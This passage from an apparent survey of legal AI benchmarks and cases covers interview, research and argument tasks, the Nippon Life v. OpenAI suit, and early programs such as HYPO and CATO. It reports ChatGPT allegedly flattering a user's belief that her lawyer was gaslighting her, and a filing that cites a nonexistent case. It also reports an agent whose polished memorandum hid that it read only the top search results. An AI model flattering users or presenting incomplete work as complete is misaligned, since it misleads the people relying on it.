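The second task took it as given that something was missing, and the model had to ask about it. It passed if, within two rounds, it asked at least one question that concerned the point in dispute and that the client could answer. Claude Opus 5 again did best, passing 74.2% of the time. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, had beaten all five open general-purpose models at recognising incomplete conversations, but it passed this task only 61.7% of the time, less often than most of them. This suggests that a model can recognise that a story is incomplete without being able to ask the right question.

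The third task was to predict whether the court had granted, partly granted or dismissed each of the plaintiff's claims. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the courts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its distance from the court's decision, so predicting that a dismissed claim was granted counts four times as much as predicting that it was partly granted.

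| Conversation given to the model | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Incomplete, model asks its own questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Incomplete, questions miss the missing facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Incomplete, questions recover the missing facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Complete | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

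Claude Opus 5 closed about 40% of the performance gap between incomplete and complete conversations by asking its own questions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed about a quarter, and two of the ten models did slightly worse after asking.

For the third and fourth rows of the table, Zhang and colleagues showed the models the key facts and had them write questions that would either avoid or recover the missing ones. These rows therefore show how much good questions help, not how often models ask them. All three models did worse with questions that avoided the missing facts than with no questions, perhaps because a longer conversation makes an incomplete story look complete.

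The simulated clients in these tests answered promptly and accurately. In another test, the client gave an incomplete or mistaken first answer and corrected it in the next turn. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.450, even though the model did not have to detect the mistake.

Scores also fell as cases became more complex, which Zhang and colleagues measured by the average number of legal provisions that judgments cite for each type of claim. On the second task, the three models in the table averaged about 79% in family cases, 68% in disputes over work and services, and 66% in a group that includes sales, leases and loans. They were best at asking about facts that decide who is liable or who owns something, and worst at asking about facts that determine an amount, such as how much of a loan the borrower still owes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a missing figure is harder to notice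 when the figures are scattered through a story. Disputes over amounts were common in the contract cases that cited the most provisions, so it is hard to tell whether the amounts or the legal complexity caused the difficulty.

Whatever the cause, this is a problem for automated debt recovery. Unpaid invoices and loans are among the first claims that firms automate, but they belong to the groups in which these models asked the fewest useful questions.

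LexPilot is still easier than a real interview in some ways. It excludes cases with counterclaims, and the only facts it leaves out are ones that decided the case. A real client leaves out many things, and the interviewer has to work out which of them matter. The "complete" conversations also rely on facts that a court established after hearing both sides. No lawyer has those facts at a first meeting, so even a perfect interviewer might not reach the scores in the last row.

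### Typing errors and irrelevant detail

The conversations in LexPilot are incomplete but tidy, whereas Lou and Shin kept every fact and made the text messy. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, and gave them to GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. These are small OpenAI models, much older than those in LexPilot.

In one test Lou and Shin put a typing error in every fourth, third or second word, so that "legal" might become "lgal" or "lehal". In another they added sentences describing beautiful scenery. Some versions had 10 or 30 of these sentences on each side of the question. Others had two between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices. They also removed the line breaks so that the layout would not reveal where the question was.

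Accuracy generally fell, although more typing errors did not always mean lower accuracy, and the ranking of the three models changed in every test. Lou and Shin show the size of the drop in charts, without percentages in the text. They do not claim firm conclusions, and the sample is too small to support any. A model that would get 60% of such questions right in the long run could easily score from 50% to 70% on 100 of them. Using the same questions throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a small drop or a change in ranking could still be chance.

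Scenery is also much easier to ignore than the irrelevant parts of a client's story. A tenant may describe the landlord's insults at length or repeat a friend's mistaken view of the law, and both seem to bear on the case. Lou and Shin chose scenery as an easy test and expect details that seem relevant to do more harm, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Their questions also included no false statements and left out no facts, and the answer choices gave the models a good idea of what was at issue.

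Lou and Shin worry that better models will mostly help people who already have lawyers to prepare the facts. LexPilot offers some evidence for and against this. Claude Opus 5 scored highest both with complete facts and when it had to ask for them, so a person without a lawyer would still have done best with the strongest model. But its score fell by 0.128 points when it had to ask, compared with 0.083 for the weaker Qwen3.8 Max, so a well-prepared account helped users of the better model more.

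### Explaining the law and finding local help

An interview should also establish where the client can get help. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). Legal aid experts helped develop the 252 scenarios in the published evaluation, which covered the law of six American states. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, while GPT-5 played the person seeking help. An automated evaluator marked each conversation against criteria that experts had written.

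The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30% to 50% of those for identifying a specific service, such as a local legal aid group or a court's self-help centre. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.4%, though its lead over the next two systems was within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the level Vals AI set for a dependable first contact.

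A model can explain eviction law from general sources, but it needs current information about local services to make a good referral. It may also have to ask the client which county they live in and how much they earn. Many models instead named a national directory, which appeared in at least 70% of the final answers from 21 of the systems. A tenant who receives a directory still has to work out which of the listed services covers their area.

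The evaluation measured the quality of the answers, not whether anyone obtained help. Even a correct referral may not lead to help. According to a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which EconoTimes also cites, American legal aid organisations turned away 49% of requests because they lacked resources.

That shortage is also a reason to let software do the first interview. Stanford Justice Innovation points out that people could answer a chatbot's questions at any hour and at their own pace, without waiting on hold or immediately telling a stranger something personal. Some clients may reveal more this way than in a hurried phone call. These are expected benefits, so a project that relies on them should check whether the chatbot collects better facts.

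### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

An American lawsuit concerns a woman who turned to a chatbot after her lawyer gave her an answer she did not like. Most of the story comes from the complaint that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The insurer took no part in the conversations it describes and makes these allegations "upon information and belief".

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits under her employer's policy until Nippon Life stopped them in November 2021. She sued, and the parties settled in January 2024. She released the insurer from all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again. A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and omissions. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened.

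Nippon Life alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT said he was. She then allegedly dismissed her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case. If the account is accurate, ChatGPT's answer was an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to accept what its user asserts.

The lawyer's standard answer was almost right, but a federal court can reopen a case on a few narrow grounds, so the facts of the settlement mattered. According to the complaint, the motion argued that Dela Torre's own former lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that she saw some of the terms only later. For the alleged pressure, the motion relied on Rule 60(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers fraud or misconduct by an opposing party. A lawyer who asked who had pressured her would have seen at once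 that the rule did not fit. It is unclear from Nippon Life's account whether ChatGPT asked her this.

The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, writing in the order, as the complaint quotes it, that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". According to Nippon Life, the judge also found the settlement valid and enforceable. These findings concern Dela Torre's settlement, not OpenAI.

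In March 2025 she added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. The insurer says that she has since filed 44 motions and other requests in that lawsuit with ChatGPT's help, and that one of her filings cites a case that does not exist. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the court's process and practising law without a licence. It is asking for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

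OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, its main arguments are that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, that the judge in her own cases was responsible for deciding whether her arguments were appropriate, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) explains OpenAI's further argument that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the system and is responsible for it.

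According to Nippon Life's own dates, Dela Torre wanted to reopen her case before she consulted ChatGPT, which helps OpenAI on one point. The insurer can respond that she might have given up, or filed far less, without the chatbot. The case against OpenAI was still pending on 9 October 2026.

### How many self-represented litigants use AI

Nippon Life attributes the filings to ChatGPT partly because of their style, including the phrasing, the layout and a scales-of-justice icon. Its stronger evidence is that Dela Torre described ChatGPT in one filing as a tool for people like her. Most litigants leave no such statement, so researchers often have to estimate how common AI use is from the text alone. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by self-represented litigants, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

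The share that actually involved AI could be lower or higher, because detectors make mistakes in both directions. If a detector catches a fraction *c* of AI-written filings and wrongly flags a fraction *w* of the others, the true share is:

(flagged share − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose a detector flags 18% of filings. If it catches 80% of AI-written filings and wrongly flags 12% of the rest, the true share of AI-written filings is about 9%. If it catches only half and wrongly flags 1%, the true share is about 35%. These error rates are invented to show how much the estimate depends on them. Researchers can measure false alarms by running the detector on filings from before ChatGPT. Missed AI-written filings are harder to measure because people edit the text and newer models write differently.

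Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether a litigant used a chatbot just to improve the wording or relied on it for the whole case. It also could not show whether the chatbot asked about missing facts before drafting the document.

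## Finding the law when authority is thin, conflicting or changed

Once a lawyer knows the facts, they look for authorities (the statutes, regulations and court decisions that can support an argument). The lawyer frames a legal question, searches for authorities that bear on it, reads them, reconciles any that conflict, and checks that each was in force at the relevant time. These steps overlap because a case found partway through often changes the question.

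An atypical dispute can go wrong at any of these steps. In the trailer dispute, a lawyer who asks only whether a lessee may withhold rent for defective goods has framed the question too broadly and may never find the rules on finance leases. A search may turn up no Virginia decision on what it means to "select" goods. The lawyer still has to reconcile the general and special rules on rent, and to check which wording applied when the haulier signed.

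### Legal Research Bench

The trailer question comes from Legal Research Bench, which tests agents on this whole process. Fifteen practising American lawyers, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed its 413 questions. Each question took about four hours of lawyers' time. The lawyers invented facts to make it less likely that a model could reproduce the answer from its training data. Where the law might change, they specified which date's law the agent should apply. Vals AI included only questions with answers objective enough for lawyers to agree on.

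For each question, the lawyers also wrote a reference answer and a list of items that any correct answer must contain, such as the central conclusion, a particular statute or an exception. Each list has about nine items on average. The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of questions for which the answer contains every item. An answer also fails if any of its web links is invalid or leads to something other than the cited authority. Vals AI marks this strictly because an answer that omits one critical point may still seem sound, which can make it more dangerous than an obviously wrong one.

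In Vals AI's paper, the trailer question is graded on 12 items, and five of the 13 models got full marks. Claude Opus 4.8 failed because its answer missed one item, though all eight authorities it cited were genuine. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but failed because it cited nothing.

All-pass rates fall quickly as the list grows. If a model met each of nine items 94% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would meet all nine only 57% of the time:

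0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57

Real errors tend to cluster, but the pass rate was still lower on questions with more items. The 13 models together passed 41.8% of the questions with six items or fewer and 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks but fully answered only 42.9% of the questions. In about 41% of failures, the answer missed at least one item that the lawyers had weighted most heavily.

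GPT-5.4, a language model, marks the answers. To test it, Vals AI had the model and three lawyers mark the same 341 items. The model agreed with the lawyers' majority 87.4% of the time, while the lawyers agreed with one another 83.4% of the time on average. On whether a whole answer passed or failed, the model agreed with the majority 86.7% of the time, so about one verdict in seven or eight is open to dispute. When it erred, it was slightly more often too strict than too lenient, so the published scores may be a little low.

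On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of 91 models with 55.77%, passing 116 of the 208 questions that Vals AI uses for ranking. Three other models passed 115, so the order at the top means little. Of the 13 models in the paper, released between February and June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 43.75% on the same questions. The best score has therefore risen by 12 percentage points within months.

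The scores vary widely by area of law. A question can belong to more than one area.

| Area of law | Questions | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30 | 48.8% | 80.0% |
| Administrative and regulatory | 66 | 39.9% | 69.7% |
| Civil litigation | 27 | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Business and commercial | 43 | 30.7% | 62.8% |
| Constitutional and civil rights | 38 | 29.0% | 55.3% |
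| Criminal | 57 | 27.8% | 59.6% |
| Immigration | 11 | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Family | 22 | 15.9% | 45.5% |

The best score in family law was 10 out of only 22 questions, but family law was also the hardest area in the paper's larger set. One plausible reason is that American family law varies by state and leaves much to the judge, whereas health law often has detailed written regulations that an agent can find online. Models did do better on questions about regulations than on questions that required applying precedents to new facts.

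The benchmark leaves out the questions in Hart's penumbra because the lawyers had to agree on the answers. It can include a question on which courts disagree only if lawyers agree on how to describe the disagreement. No lawyer took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 56%.

### Why models score near 89% on LegalBench

LegalBench is an older collection of legal reasoning tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Most tasks give the model a short text and require a short answer. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard with 88.56%, taking about nine seconds per answer. It scored 49.52% on Legal Research Bench, taking about 22 minutes per answer.

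Part of the difference comes from how the answers are marked. LegalBench scores each short answer separately, whereas a research answer fails entirely if one item is missing. With partial credit, the best models in the Legal Research Bench paper earned about 85% of the marks, close to their LegalBench scores.

But marking does not explain everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 87.40% on LegalBench, about a point behind Claude Fable 5, but its 20.67% on Legal Research Bench was less than half of Claude Fable 5's score. Both models can evidently apply a rule to a text someone gives them. They differ much more in whether they find and read the right texts and produce a complete answer from them.

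Vals AI also ran the 13 models without search tools. Claude Opus 4.8's all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and every other model also did much worse. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 63% of the marks, so it could supply a good deal of law without searching, but rarely enough for a complete answer with sources. A lawyer who has already found the relevant clause may therefore get good help from a model that would do badly at finding it.

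### Framing the question, and a comparison with lawyers

An agent that misunderstands a question will search the wrong body of law, however well it searches. The best illustration is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which gave lawyers and AI products the same 200 research questions. American law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, contributed the questions, which were typical of their everyday work. In July 2025 Vals AI put them to ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Another firm supplied lawyers with research experience, who had two weeks to answer and could use any tool except generative AI.

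Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40%, and clarity for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The AI products did better on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types.

One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised these as finance terms, looked up the law on selling securities, and scored 100%. The AI products treated the question as one about real estate or found the wrong provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%. On another question, about whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers, who gave the basic rule but little on the exceptions, scored 18%.

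The lawyers lost marks throughout for being brief, because the scorers compared each answer with a reference answer and deducted points for anything missing. But the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. A client may prefer a short, correct answer to a longer one that is more likely to be completely wrong, even if the longer one scores better on average. The test also made framing easier than it is in practice, since each question named the jurisdiction to search. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, as a lawyer normally would when a request is ambiguous.

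The three largest research platforms are missing from the results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex agreed to but withdrew before publication, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before it publishes, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) confirms that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. This rule probably persuades more companies to join, but the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform, since a vendor with poor results has more reason to withdraw.

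The study supports the view that AI products matched or beat ordinary lawyers on everyday research questions in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about atypical disputes. Only 14 questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's score was no lower.

### Searching and reading

In that study, the AI tools and the lawyers all had trouble with the one question that required a search of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi relied on someone else's incomplete summary, and ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers but cited few authoritative sources. Search engines are poorly suited to this task because they return the documents that best match a query, while the researcher needs every provision that meets a legal test.

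*What Is the Law?* (Ho, Surani and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) for this purpose. STARA divides a legal code into provisions and attaches to each one the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions needed to understand it. An optional keyword filter can reduce the number of provisions, though it can also remove a relevant one that uses unexpected words. A language model then decides whether each remaining provision meets the researcher's criteria.

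In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) compared STARA's results with a list compiled by a Supreme Court justice. In 2010 the Court struck down a law that protected members of an accounting regulator from dismissal. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and added a 43-page appendix of federal offices whose heads the government could dismiss only for good cause, to show how far the ruling might reach. The US Code has over 60,000 pages, and Ho and Martin assume that Breyer's staff took several days to search it. STARA found 93% of the office heads on the list in under an hour.

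It also found at least eight that the list had missed and that plausibly belonged on it. One was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from dismissal the Supreme Court struck down about ten years later. A lawyer arguing about the reach of the 2010 ruling would have wanted to know about that office. Ho helped develop STARA, so the comparison comes from an interested party, but anyone can check the provisions against the published code.

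STARA was less accurate on state law. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, gave it 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. They checked the answers against a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling. STARA matched the survey 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a Westlaw tool and 64% for one from Lexis. Afane and colleagues found that some mismatches arose because the government lawyers had missed laws, such as those creating programmes in Maryland and Vermont that let people start a business while receiving benefits.

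Correcting such omissions raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues made these corrections only for their own system's apparent errors, so 83% is the fair figure to compare with the commercial tools. The corrections still show that a careful survey by experienced lawyers can contain many gaps.

A general-purpose agent may search much less thoroughly than its finished work suggests. Ho and Martin asked one, based on Claude Fable 5, to determine whether a federal agency had adequately answered certain public objections when it decided to withdraw its environmental review regulations. The public had sent 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the agent read more than 500,000 words of them and wrote a structured memorandum with quotations and precise references. Ho and Martin found it a useful starting point, but they saw in the agent's search log that it had retrieved only the top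 ten results each time.

Nobody could have learned this from the memorandum alone, because every quotation in it could be accurate and it could still lack an objection that only one group had raised. Such an omission is especially harmful in an atypical dispute, where the deciding authority may be an obscure decision that ranks low in the search results because its wording differs from the query. A lawyer who relies on an agent's research should therefore check which searches it ran and how many results it read, as well as its citations.

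Running more searches is not enough either. In the Legal Research Bench paper, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 tool calls per question and had the highest all-pass rate, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and passed only 15.5% of the questions. Vals AI observed that the stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and verifying authorities. On the trailer question, Grok 4.3 never used the case-law search, cited three authorities from the open web and earned 76% of the marks.

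### When there is little law to find

Before agents could search, models had to rely on their training data, and they recalled famous cases best. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with more than 800,000 queries about randomly chosen American federal cases, ranging from who wrote an opinion to what the court had decided. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

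The models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases, more about appeal court cases and the most about trial court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, errors were much less common for roughly the most prominent tenth, which Dahl and colleagues identified from how other cases cite them. The models made the most errors about the oldest and newest cases. This pattern was bad for ordinary litigants, whose cases mostly begin and end in trial courts.

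These models are now obsolete, and a current agent can look a case up. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) more recently tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without search. Law students and the project's lawyers wrote the 1,042 questions, and experts reviewed them. Researchers have tested models on Colombian law far less than on American law, and the models probably saw less of it in training.

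On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. On questions that required a written answer, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1. This score measures how closely the statements in an answer match those in an expert's answer, not the share of answers that were correct, so a correct answer that includes other points loses marks. In one sample, a legal team judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while an automated grader judged 8.8% of them useful.

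The citations were a clearer problem. Manrique and colleagues had a model check 5,140 references to Colombian statutes and other legal rules. It judged that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real provision that did not support the point, and 1.6% cited something that did not exist. A legal team that individually checked a sample of the references agreed with the checking model about 91% of the time. GPT-5.4 gave the right reference 90.3% of the time, and the weakest model 23.1%. A lawyer who confirms only that a cited provision exists would therefore miss nearly all of the bad references.

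The hardest written questions were mostly about exact facts. The models had their lowest average score on a question about who wrote a particular 2025 court ruling, and four of the ten hardest questions were about article numbers in a 2022 statute on conciliation. Some of this law was too recent to be in the models' training data, which is consistent with what Dahl and colleagues found for new cases. Manrique and colleagues did not sort cases by prominence, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether models make more errors with obscure cases.

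The Colombian results also do not show that models know Colombian law better than American law. Without search tools, the best model on Legal Research Bench fully answered only 8.7% of its American questions, but the two tests use different questions and marking. A comparison between countries would need matched questions. To compare research methods, researchers would have to run the Colombian questions again with search, which Manrique and colleagues expect to help.

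A user without search might instead put the question to several models and take the most common answer. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, the majority answer of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so agreement between models may reflect a shared misconception.

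Search also cannot find direct authority when no court has decided the point. A good researcher will say so, but a model that has to give an answer may present a loosely related case as though it settled the matter.

### Reconciling authorities that conflict

When authorities appear to conflict, a lawyer first checks whether they really do. Two decisions may differ because their facts differed, or because they applied the law of different states. If the conflict is real, the lawyer applies rules of priority. A constitution overrides a statute, a higher court's decision binds the courts beneath it, a specific provision usually prevails over a general one, and a newer provision usually prevails over an older one. These rules can also conflict, for instance when the general provision is newer.

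Some questions on Legal Research Bench require comparing jurisdictions, establishing whether courts agree, resolving conflicting precedents or working out how several bodies of law interact. The pooled all-pass rate on these questions was 20.7%, compared with 28.4% on all questions. Each of the 14 models in the breakdown did worse on these questions than on the others.

The breakdown covers only 14 older models, not the best current systems, and includes the small GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored 12.5% overall. The pooled rates seem to come from these 14 alone, because their overall scores average 28.4%, exactly the pooled figure, while all 91 models on the leaderboard average about 32%. The gap was smaller for the strongest of the 14, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 40% of the questions that required reconciliation and about 44% of all questions. Newer models may or may not have narrowed the gap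 further.

Across all 413 questions, the 13 models in the paper passed 20.4% of those that required reconciling authorities and 29.9% of the rest. The marking lists for the reconciliation questions were slightly shorter, so longer lists do not explain the gap. After adjusting for list length, number of sources and area of law, Vals AI estimated that needing to reconcile authorities reduced the odds of a fully correct answer by 32%, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4% to 52%.

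Agents may miss conflicting decisions because they stop searching once they find a clear, relevant authority that seems to answer the question. That document may not mention the decision that contradicts it. Vals AI's results are consistent with this explanation. Models passed only 17.9% of the questions about whether courts agree, which require finding both sides, and 25.6% of those about resolving conflicting precedents. But each group has fewer than 30 questions, too few to be confident that the difference between them is real.

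### Choosing the right version of a statute

A researcher can find the correct statute but apply the current version to events that an earlier one governs. China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, lets a nephew whose father has died inherit from an uncle in the father's place. The earlier Succession Law gave this right only to descendants of the uncle's own children. The nephew's claim may depend on when the uncle died, unless an exception applies the new rule to earlier deaths.

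*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that governed the case. The score is the number of correct provisions, each in the correct version, divided by the total number of provisions selected by the model, the court or both. If the court relied on two provisions and a model named one of them plus an irrelevant one, the model would score one-third.

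All nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed and below 0.25 when an earlier statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code where the earlier law governed. When shown a provision on its own, however, the models identified which version of the law it came from at least 88% of the time, and all of them correctly answered more than 80% of general questions about which version applies when. They mostly failed to use this knowledge when a case did not prompt them to.

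Many of the models did better when Huang and colleagues added a hint to consider the timing of events and whether the new law applied to the past. The hint did not reveal which version of the law was right. On the cases under earlier law, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 0.14 to almost 0.5, and GPT-5.4 at its high-effort setting rose from 0.237 to 0.416. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.16 even with a more detailed hint.

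Huang and colleagues deliberately set up their cases so that half fell under earlier law. Such cases become rarer as a new code ages, so in practice a system could have this fault and still have good overall accuracy, much as with the failed triage in the invented example.

These results seem to conflict with those from Legal Research Bench, where questions about changed law were not especially difficult. The pooled rate on questions about whether a rule still stands or how it has developed was 27.3%, close to the 28.4% for all questions. In the larger set, the rate on such questions was slightly above average.

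The two tests differ in ways that may explain this. Legal Research Bench gives a date when the law may have changed, and the agent can tell what to check from a question about whether a precedent is still valid, much as it could from the hint in the Chinese study. The agent can also look up the current text. If the question concerns current law, preferring the newest version leads to the right answer, whereas it led to the wrong one in the Chinese cases under earlier law. Confirming this would require running the same agents on both kinds of question.

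A lawyer can take the simple precaution of giving the AI the date of each important event and asking which version of the law governs it. Claude Opus 4.6's results are a reason to check the answer against the statute's commencement and transitional provisions. Restricting a search to documents from the right year is not enough, because someone still has to decide which event determines the applicable law. For a guarantee signed in 2016 and called in after 2021, that could be the signing or the default.

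## Building an argument when no precedent fits

When a lawyer finds no decision on the point, they have to argue from cases that are only partly similar. In the altered trailer dispute, the haulier's lawyer might find nothing on what it means to "select" goods. They could then look for cases that held a lender responsible for a purchase because of its advice, and argue that the same reasoning applies. The lessor's lawyer will respond that those cases are too different. Both lawyers have to work out which similarities and differences matter, a problem AI researchers took up in the 1980s.

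### How HYPO argued from cases

Kevin Ashley wrote HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secret disputes, for his 1987 doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A trade secret is business information, such as a recipe or a manufacturing process, that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A company can sue someone who takes its secret improperly, but the result depends heavily on how well the company guarded the secret and how the other side obtained it.

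HYPO stored 30 cases and 13 "dimensions", each describing a kind of fact that strengthens or weakens a claim. On one dimension, for example, the claim gets weaker as the plaintiff reveals the secret to more people. The user entered the facts of a new dispute in a formal language, as in Gardner's program. HYPO then identified which dimensions applied and which nearly applied, and could prompt the user for more facts.

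Next, HYPO ranked the stored cases by what they had in common with the new dispute. One case ranked above another if it had all the same features in common with the dispute, plus at least one more. If each case shared something with the dispute that the other lacked, neither ranked higher. HYPO then used the best matches to build an argument in three turns. First, one side cited a favourable precedent and listed its similarities to the dispute. The opponent then pointed out differences and cited other precedents. Finally, the first side explained how those precedents differed from the dispute.

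HYPO could also invent hypothetical cases by moving the dispute along a dimension, such as how many possible partners a company told about its process. A company that told one may have a good claim. If it would lose that claim by telling a hundred, its lawyer needs a reason for drawing the line somewhere in between.

CATO, a later program that Vincent Aleven developed to teach law students, replaced dimensions with factors. A factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. This loses some detail but makes comparisons easier to follow.

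### A trade-secret dispute with two precedents

This dispute is invented, but its factors come from CATO. A small company has a process for coating metal. It explains the process to a large manufacturer during licensing talks, after the manufacturer signs a nondisclosure agreement. The talks fail, and the manufacturer starts selling an identical product. A good engineer could have reverse engineered the process by examining the coating.

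| Factor | Favours | New dispute | Precedent A (plaintiff won) | Precedent B (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| Reverse engineering could reveal the information | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
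| The products are identical | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each precedent shares three factors with the new dispute, but not the same three, so HYPO would rank neither above the other.

The company cites precedent A, in which the plaintiff also revealed its secret in negotiations, had a nondisclosure agreement and sued over an identical product. The manufacturer answers that the plaintiff in A had security measures and a product that nobody could have reverse engineered. The manufacturer also cites precedent B, in which the defendant won despite selling an identical product. The company replies that the defendant in B had not signed a nondisclosure agreement.

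The manufacturer has found two differences from A, while the company has found only one from B. But some differences are easier to explain away than others. CATO therefore groups factors under broader concerns, and groups those concerns under legal issues. A simplified version of this hierarchy is enough to compare the three differences:

- **Security measures.** These show that a plaintiff tried to keep its information secret, but so does a nondisclosure agreement. The company can downplay the difference, because its agreement served the same purpose.
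- **Reverse engineering.** This concerns whether outsiders could obtain the information, and the plaintiff in A had no weakness there. The manufacturer can emphasise the difference. But secrecy and availability both bear on a larger issue, which is whether the information was a trade secret at all. The plaintiff in A was weak on that issue too, because it had revealed the information in negotiations, and it still won. The company can use this to downplay the difference.
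- **The nondisclosure agreement.** The plaintiff in B had nothing to show that it had tried to protect its secret. The company can emphasise this difference, and the manufacturer has no similar fact in B with which to downplay it.

On this analysis the company has the better argument, though a judge could still disagree. The manufacturer's position is much stronger if reverse engineering the process takes an afternoon than if it takes two years, and a yes-or-no factor can't record that difference. The company could answer that the manufacturer learned the process in the talks and never reverse engineered anything. The company's lawyer should also ask about security measures before the hearing, since "not mentioned" may only mean that nobody asked.

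A fixed list of factors is least useful when the important fact is new. Suppose one of the company's employees had pasted the process into a public chatbot. CATO has a factor for disclosing secrets to outsiders, but someone has to decide whether the chatbot's operator counts as an outsider. Language models can at least read the client's own account and suggest arguments for both sides.

### Testing language models on distinctions

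Ashley later helped test whether language models can do the kind of analysis that CATO taught. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind LexPilot, used software to generate pairs of imaginary cases with four factors each. A conventional program worked out the correct answers from formal rules. The models received the factors, the definitions, step-by-step instructions and a worked example, plus the hierarchy for the later tasks.

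The model did three tasks, each with 253 pairs of cases. In the first, it listed every difference that made the precedent a poorer match. In the second, it judged whether a lawyer could emphasise one such difference and whether an opponent could downplay it. In the third, it listed all the significant differences, meaning those that a lawyer could emphasise and an opponent could not downplay.

All six models scored 100% on the first task. The table gives their accuracy on the other two tasks and the average number of reasoning tokens they used on the third.

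| Model | Second task | Third task | Tokens when right (third task) | Tokens when wrong (third task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.09% | 23.32% | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.77% | 21.74% | 7,371 | 6,896 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 78.66% | 33.99% | 15,393 | 16,134 |
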